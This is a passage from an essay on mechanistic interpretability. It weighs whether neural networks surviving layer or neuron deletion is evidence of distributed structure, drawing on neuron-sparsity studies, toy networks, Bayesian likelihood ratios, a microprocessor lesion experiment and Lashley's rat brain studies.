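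Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, the classifier with the curve-detecting circuit, with newer architectural features but at the same size and on the same data. The share of readable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99 to 100 percent. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) had one main job, and about another 7 percent had two related jobs. Cammarata warns that such figures depend on where one stops counting weak activations and on what counts as one job.

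A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.

The set of weak neurons changes from token to token, so this result doesn't mean the model could lose 92 percent of its neurons. A neuron that responds to Colorado may be inactive for pages and then matter a lot in a passage about Denver. Average loss can also rise only slightly when a model loses a specific ability, as the layer experiments showed for arithmetic.

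Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. A judge model given the description could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though comparing against random text made the test easier. More impressively, the descriptions helped a model write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

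They arrive at these descriptions partly by tracing which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output. They take a neuron's meaning to include its place in the network. Their results support studying components, but give little support for studying them in isolation.

In the main reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (November 28, 2026), inneratom-ai objected that the sparsity figures came from a single model. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each must keep per token for loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number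 needed still rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's figure is also low partly because Tigges and colleagues left out the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which runs on every token alongside the experts that the router chooses. If its neurons are included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under their rule, or 12 percent if all the neurons are ranked together. inneratom-ai adds that an expert's neurons may look selective because the router sends them similar tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when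 a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead. Nobody has run this check on the model Goodfire used, where routing depends less on what the token is.

The neurons may still be readable despite these results. inneratom-ai counted neurons and has yet to test the claim that 90 percent of poles have one main job. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises a different objection, pointing out that the results depend on the texts researchers feed the model. The post proposes tests on invented patterns, gibberish and attempts to bypass a model's safety training, since safety researchers most want to explain behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Goodfire's agents wrote texts that go slightly beyond ordinary data, but these don't resolve this objection.

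Older evidence also counts against neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with the directions along which the network's activity varies most. The directions gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand. However, AlexNet has no skip connections, and if Cammarata is right that old architectures caused much of the mess in neurons, the result may not carry over to current models.

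Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests how both sides could be partly right. The residual stream needs to compress much more than the neurons do, so it may well represent more concepts than it has dimensions. Doing the same in the neurons would create too much interference. On this view, a researcher could interpret neurons one by one but would need to look at patterns across dimensions to interpret the stream.

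### Distributed yet readable

A neuron can seem to have no single function when judged by what makes it fire, yet have a clear one when judged by what it adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The two are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John".

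In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Moving neurons' outputs to other layers showed that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This helps explain why a network can still work after losing a layer, because the remaining layers' outputs mean much the same to the parts of the network that use them. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had considered a shared format as one explanation for Mamba's robustness, but they couldn't rule out that different stretches of the network used different formats.

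Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

A fact can be distributed across neurons that are individually readable. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. Six neurons each raise the score of "John" over "Luke" by 1, and the rest of the network favours "Luke" by 2, so "John" wins by 4. Deleting any one of the six leaves "John" ahead by 3, and a researcher would have to delete five to change the answer. The fact is distributed because no neuron carries it alone. But one of the six might promote the names of apostles and another the names of Gospels, and each would be readable by itself.

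A function could also be distributed in a way that makes single components uninformative. Suppose a light is on whenever an odd number of three switches is up. You can't tell whether the light is on without knowing the positions of all three. This kind of distribution is fragile, because changing any one switch changes the light. A network could protect such a pattern by storing it redundantly, but behaviour that survives a deletion is at least as consistent with a sum in which each component adds a share that can be read on its own.

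So premise 4 fails for facts stored in this way, for much the same reason as it fails for the name movers. Each neuron is expendable but still provides part of the explanation. A weaker form of Hendrycks and Hiscott's conclusion still holds, because no single neuron explains why "John" wins by 4 rather than by 1. To explain that margin, a researcher has to know which neurons fire together and what their contributions add up to.

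Single neurons can also do some of the practical tasks that representation engineering uses patterns for. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) added the output lists of chosen neurons to a model's stream, which steered its behaviour about as well as methods that need training. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

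Steering is imperfect evidence of meaning, though. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that steered towards separate tasks when added alone, but towards an unrelated third task when added together. Hewitt set out to find such vectors, so they may be rare in ordinary use. But they are a problem for anyone who assigns fixed meanings to directions in the stream, whether those directions come from one neuron or a population.

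If the largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for each token, nobody can explain a page of its output by going through them one by one, even if each neuron is readable. Any usable explanation has to group them. Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to break models down into interpretable components, is now putting more effort into describing models at several levels of abstraction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives mostly practical reasons for the change, such as the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models, and does not base it on any finding that the components are meaningless.

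## When does robustness stop being evidence of distributed structure?

GPT-2 small and Mamba both keep working after many deletions, even though particular parts of them do identifiable jobs. Surviving a deletion therefore doesn't prove that a network spreads a function over many parts. It can still be evidence of this, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often networks organised in other ways would survive the same deletion.

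### Four networks that survive the same deletion

Four hypothetical networks each have three layers and a stream that holds a single number. The stream starts at 0, each layer adds a number to it, and the network succeeds if the final number is above 0.6.

In the idle network, layer 1 adds 1 and the other layers add nothing. In the backup network, layer 1 adds 1, layer 2 adds 1 only if its input is below 0.6, and layer 3 adds nothing. In the distributed network, every layer adds 1/3. In the refining network, every layer adds half the gap between the stream and 1, so the stream goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875.

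All four networks succeed when layer 2 is deleted. The idle and backup networks still end at 1, and the distributed network ends at 0.67. The refining network ends at 0.75 because layer 3 now closes half of the gap that layer 1 left.

Only the distributed and refining networks have distributed structure. In these two, a single layer alone would bring the stream to 0.33 or 0.5, which isn't enough. Layer 1 does everything in the idle network, and either layer 1 or layer 2 can do everything in the backup network.

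To tell the four apart, an experimenter can delete layer 1 instead and measure what layer 2 adds.

| Network | Output, intact | Output without layer 2 | Layer 2 adds, intact | Layer 2 adds, without layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Distributed | 1 | 0.67 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Refining | 0.875 | 0.75 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The experimenter needs both of the last two columns. Their difference is δ, the joint part that Kim and Lim measured. It would be zero for both the idle and the distributed network, so it can't distinguish a layer that does nothing from one that always does a third of the work.

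The experiments on self-repair made this kind of comparison in real models, where backup and refinement are harder to tell apart. A backup may respond gradually, as the counterweights found by Ahmad and colleagues do, and one that is already partly active looks much like refinement.

Suppose a fifth network has three layers that each add 1 whatever they receive. The measurement can't distinguish it from the distributed network, because in both, layer 2's contribution stays the same when layer 1 is deleted. But the fifth network's layers are copies, and any one of them is enough. Deleting two layers at once does distinguish the networks, since the network of copies ends at 1 and succeeds, while the distributed network ends at 0.33 and fails.

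### How much survival is worth

Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(survival | distributed structure) / P(survival | rival)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Survival is evidence for distributed structure only to the extent that survival is less likely under the rival explanation. All four toy networks are certain to survive the loss of layer 2, so the ratio is 1 and their survival doesn't favour either explanation.

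Picking the layer at random helps a little, because the idle network survives only two of the three possible deletions, while the others survive all three. If the four networks start out equally likely, the probability of distributed structure is 50 percent, and it rises to about 55 percent after one success. If the network survives all three deletions, each tested separately, the idle network is ruled out and the probability rises to 67 percent. Single deletions can't raise it further, because the backup network also survives all of them.

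A single deletion is even less informative in a deep network. If four layers of a 32-layer model perform all the computation and the other 28 do nothing, deleting one layer at random leaves the model unharmed 88 percent of the time. Surviving the deletion therefore favours distributed structure over this concentrated structure by a likelihood ratio of at most 1.14. Premise 3, that most layers are dispensable one at a time, is also true of this model.

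Deleting 12 layers at random is a much better test. The chance of missing all four working layers is

C(28, 12) / C(32, 12) ≈ 0.13

If an experimenter removes 12 of the 32 layers at random, a distributed model in which each layer adds 1/32 would end at 0.625 and still succeed. The ratio is then about 7.4, which is fairly strong evidence for distributed structure. But if the experimenter searches for the 12 most dispensable layers, the model with 28 idle layers is certain to succeed too, and the ratio falls back to 1. Experiments that remove the same number of layers can therefore provide very different evidence, depending on how the experimenters chose the layers.

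What survival shows also depends on the pass mark. If the toy networks had to exceed 0.7, the distributed network would fail after any single deletion, while the idle network would still succeed without layer 2. Survival would then be evidence against equal shares. This is why Wang, Lyu and colleagues could reasonably treat damage, rather than survival, as evidence that competition maths draws on layers throughout a model. The damage has another possible explanation, though, because a chain of separate, indispensable steps would also fail after every deletion.

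### Five ways the inference fails

Anything that would let a network without distributed structure survive weakens the inference. Five such things recur in the layer-removal experiments.

1. The layer was idle, or nearly so, as many late layers in language models seem to be.
2. Another part took over, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do for the name movers.
3. The measure was narrow. A layer that a model needs for arithmetic can look idle on a multiple-choice test.
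4. The experimenter repaired the network. If layer 1 of the idle toy network is missing, a little training could teach layer 2 to add 1. The repaired network succeeds even though the original depended entirely on one layer.
5. The experimenter picked layers because they were removable. Most pruning methods do this, for good practical reasons.

Hendrycks and Hiscott could answer that some experiments avoid the last two problems. Veit and colleagues deleted modules at random and without repair, and Lad and colleagues deleted every layer of their models in turn. These studies support the argument best, but an experimenter still has to rule out idle layers and backups separately.

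The more idle layers a network has, the more a researcher can learn from the few that work. In the idle toy network, a researcher who understands layer 1 understands the whole computation. Studying the idle layers is a waste of time, but that doesn't justify a top-down approach to the whole network.

### A chip with removable parts

Neuroscientists have long inferred the function of brain areas from the effects of damage. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this method on a machine whose workings are known, using a simulation of the processor from an early Atari games console. They removed transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

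The chip has 3,510 transistors. Removing any one of 1,565 made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. About 45 percent of the transistors were therefore dispensable on this test, although engineers had divided the chip into registers, an arithmetic unit and other modules with known functions. If the alternative to distributed structure is a machine like this chip, surviving one random deletion favours distributed structure by a factor of at most about 2.2. That figure doesn't apply to language models, partly because a transistor is a far smaller share of a chip than a layer is of a model. But the chip shows that a machine made of specialised modules can have many dispensable parts.

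Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game, so a transistor whose removal had no effect might still be essential later in the game or for other software.

Removals that caused damage were misleading too. Some stopped only one game, but the transistors implement simple functions, such as adding. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong is therefore not a "Donkey Kong transistor", and the lesion is little evidence of what it does in other games. The same caution applies to calling layer 23 of Qwen-2.5-7B a maths layer. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would reveal more if the chip were repeating a single operation. The one-digit sums that Shrestha and colleagues used come closer to this than the word problems in GSM8K do.

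The chip gives some support to Hendrycks and Hiscott's wider view. Engineers explain a processor mainly through modules such as registers, largely without referring to individual transistors. But neither removing transistors nor studying activity across the whole chip revealed the modules. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some closely followed the chip's clock or the signal for reading and writing memory, yet this gave little insight into how the chip processes information. Users of representation engineering go a step further by adding or subtracting a pattern to see whether behaviour changes.

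### Layers may be the wrong unit

A layer is a unit of architecture, but not necessarily a unit of function. If the parts that perform a function are spread across several layers, showing that a model still works after any single layer is removed is weak evidence about whether it would work without those parts.

Whether a function is distributed always depends on how the network is divided into components. For example, each layer of the distributed toy network might contain two neurons, one that adds 1/3 to the output and one that adds nothing. If a researcher divides the network by layer, it has three components and can lose any one of them. But the researcher could also divide it into two components, one containing the three neurons that contribute and the other containing the three that don't. Removing the first component takes the output to 0 and removing the second has no effect, so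 under this division a single component carries the whole function.

Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability already look for units other than the ones the architecture defines. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the variables that matter in a network's computation are generally not neurons or parameters, and that researchers have to posit and then discover them, as physicists did with subatomic particles. Williams and colleagues observe that neurons, attention heads and other obvious parts often don't match functional roles. They add that there may be no single right division, because different divisions suit different purposes, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.

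Hendrycks and Hiscott might reply that a component made of neurons from every layer is what they mean by organisation. The disagreement would then be partly about terminology. Their conclusion that components reveal little would hold only for components defined by the architecture, such as layers, and a mechanistic researcher could accept that narrower claim.

A more serious objection is that if any collection of neurons can count as a component, someone can always find one that the network can't do without, which makes the claim that components matter impossible to refute. Researchers can meet this objection by identifying the component on one set of texts and then testing the effect of removing it on new ones. The result supports the claim if removing the component does much more damage than removing random sets of neurons of the same size and activity, and if the damage is confined to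 the behaviour that the component is supposed to explain.

Layers are also less arbitrary than other slices of a network, because they run one after another and skip connections make it possible to remove each one cleanly. This makes them convenient units for experiments, but the network's computation may be easier to understand in other units.

### Does surviving reordering count against organisation?

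If a behaviour that survives without layer 12 shows that layer 12 is uninformative, then a behaviour that survives when layers 12 and 13 are swapped should show that their order is uninformative. Language models' behaviour often survives such swaps, so the rule behind premise 4, applied consistently, counts against organisation (here, the order of layers) as well as components.

Hendrycks and Hiscott can reply that their claim is about shared representations, not order. This is a good reply, because a network can survive swapping two layers only if each layer can use the input the other would have received. Networks whose layers each use their own format should rarely survive reordering, so survival is strong evidence that layers share a format.

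A shared format doesn't imply a shared function. All four toy networks still succeed if layers 1 and 2 are swapped: the idle and distributed networks end at 1, the refining network ends at 0.875, and the backup network overshoots to 2. A shared format also helps researchers study components, because if a neuron's output means much the same at most depths, as Shone and Dunlap found, they can interpret it without first working out what its position in the stack contributes.

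They could also reply that order may matter on tests where the reordered model does badly, such as maths. But deleted layers may likewise matter on tests where the model does badly without them, so anyone who accepts this argument for order has to accept it for components too.

The psychologist Karl Lashley spent decades removing parts of rats' brains. According to *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche*, he speculated that behaviour might hardly change if someone cut away the cerebral cortex, turned it through 180 degrees and let the severed fibres reconnect at random. On this view, learning depends on the total amount of tissue, and particular cells and their wiring matter little. Sperry, who had worked under Lashley, thought that specific neurons and connections were essential.

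### Lashley's rats

"Mass action" was Lashley's term for the view that performance depends on how much cortex is left. Equipotentiality, a related idea, is that an intact part of the brain can take over the functions of a missing one.

Lashley and Wiley's *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* came closer to testing distributed structure than many layer-removal experiments do. It compared 127 rats that had lost up to 65 percent of their cortex with 60 normal rats. In a maze with eight dead ends, normal rats averaged 33 errors while learning the route. Rats that had lost less than a tenth of their cortex averaged 53, and those that had lost 20 to 29 percent averaged 293. Errors rose steadily with the size of the injury, with no threshold at which learning suddenly failed.

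The location of the injury seemed to matter less. Lashley and Wiley selected rats whose injuries lay mostly in one area. These injuries averaged about 16 percent of the cortex.

| Main area of injury | Average errors |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Auditory | 92 |
| Motor | 154 |
| Visual | 157 |
| Touch and body sense | 173 |

The lower figure for the auditory area was probably real, but the groups were small, and Lashley and Wiley called their data inconclusive on whether all areas contribute equally. Some rats with large injuries learned almost as well as normal rats, and neither the location nor the depth of the injury explained why.

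W. W. Norton's textbook account, *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, describes two rival explanations for even this pattern. A rat may learn a maze through many separate links between cues and movements, some using sight and others touch or smell. Each link could have its own place in the brain, so a larger injury would destroy more of them. Or the brain may store several copies of each memory in different places, like the toy network in which every layer adds 1.

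Lashley and Wiley had considered a version of the first explanation, in which different rats rely on different senses. They rejected it because depriving rats of a sense harmed maze learning much less than damaging the matching area of cortex did. This result also counts against the textbook version, since losing sight should remove the visual links as surely as losing the visual cortex, but it doesn't count against spare copies.

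The rats in this experiment also learned the mazes after their operations, so the results show what the remaining tissue could learn, not where a normal rat stores its memory of a maze. The same limitation applies when researchers repair a network after removing layers.

The choice of test mattered too. Lashley and Wiley note that some abilities depended on a particular area and were either kept or lost entirely, while others declined with the amount of cortex lost. The Dutch physiologist Frederik Buytendijk, who repeated Lashley's earlier rat experiments in 1931, doubted that maze learning could support Lashley's claims about intelligence (Gruevska, 2022, *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?*).

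Lashley may also have looked in the wrong place. Devan, Berger and McDonald (2018) describe in *The Emergent Engram* how Robert Thompson later had more success localising memory functions in structures below the cortex. They favour a view in which memory has both local and widely distributed parts, and they don't conclude that Lashley was simply wrong. Layer-removal experiments can miss a critical part in the same way, because many leave the first or last layer in place.

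By 1950, Lashley had concluded that the lesion experiments revealed much about what and where the memory trace is not, but "nothing directly of the real nature of the memory trace" (quoted in New World Encyclopedia's *Karl Lashley*).

### Experiments that would favour distribution

A better experiment would delete increasingly large random sets of layers, without exempting any layer or repairing the network afterwards. If the layers share a function equally, no single deletion should be critical, the loss should grow with the number of missing layers, and deleting different sets of the same size should do about the same damage.

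The last condition is easy to overlook, and averages hide it. The outputs of the toy networks show why.

| Network | After deleting layer 1, 2 or 3 | With only layer 1, 2 or 3 left |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Backup | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Distributed | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Refining | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

The idle network's average output is 0.67 after one deletion and 0.33 after two, exactly the same as the distributed network's. A plot of only the averages would show the same steady decline for both. The networks differ in the spread of their results, because the idle network's output depends entirely on whether layer 1 is deleted.

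Success rates can be even more misleading. The idle network succeeds after two thirds of single deletions and one third of double deletions, which looks like a gradual decline. The distributed network always succeeds after one deletion and always fails after two. In real networks, some inputs are easier than others, so accuracy could also decline gradually when layers share the computation. Experimenters should therefore record a continuous measure, such as the model's margin in favour of the right answer, separately for each set of deleted layers.

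In the toy networks, the best evidence for distributed structure includes failures. A network that survives the deletion of any one layer but fails when any two are deleted can't be the idle network, the backup network or the one with three copies. In a real model, though, failure after several deletions may only reflect spoofing, which Li and Janson's recommended replacement constants would reduce. The experimenter should also check for backups by measuring whether the remaining layers contribute more after a deletion, and repeat the experiment on tasks that require written answers.

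Of the existing experiments, Veit and colleagues' random deletions from a 54-module image classifier come closest to supporting distributed structure, since no single module was critical and the error rose smoothly as more modules were removed. A model with a few working layers and many idle ones would not behave this way, but a model with backup layers might.

Language models fit the pattern less well. In the four that Su and colleagues tested, a few groups of layers were critical by themselves, so these models don't share all their work equally. Removing neighbouring groups together did extra damage, which could mean either that they share work or that they back each other up. Measuring what each group contributes before and after its neighbour is removed would help to distinguish these explanations.
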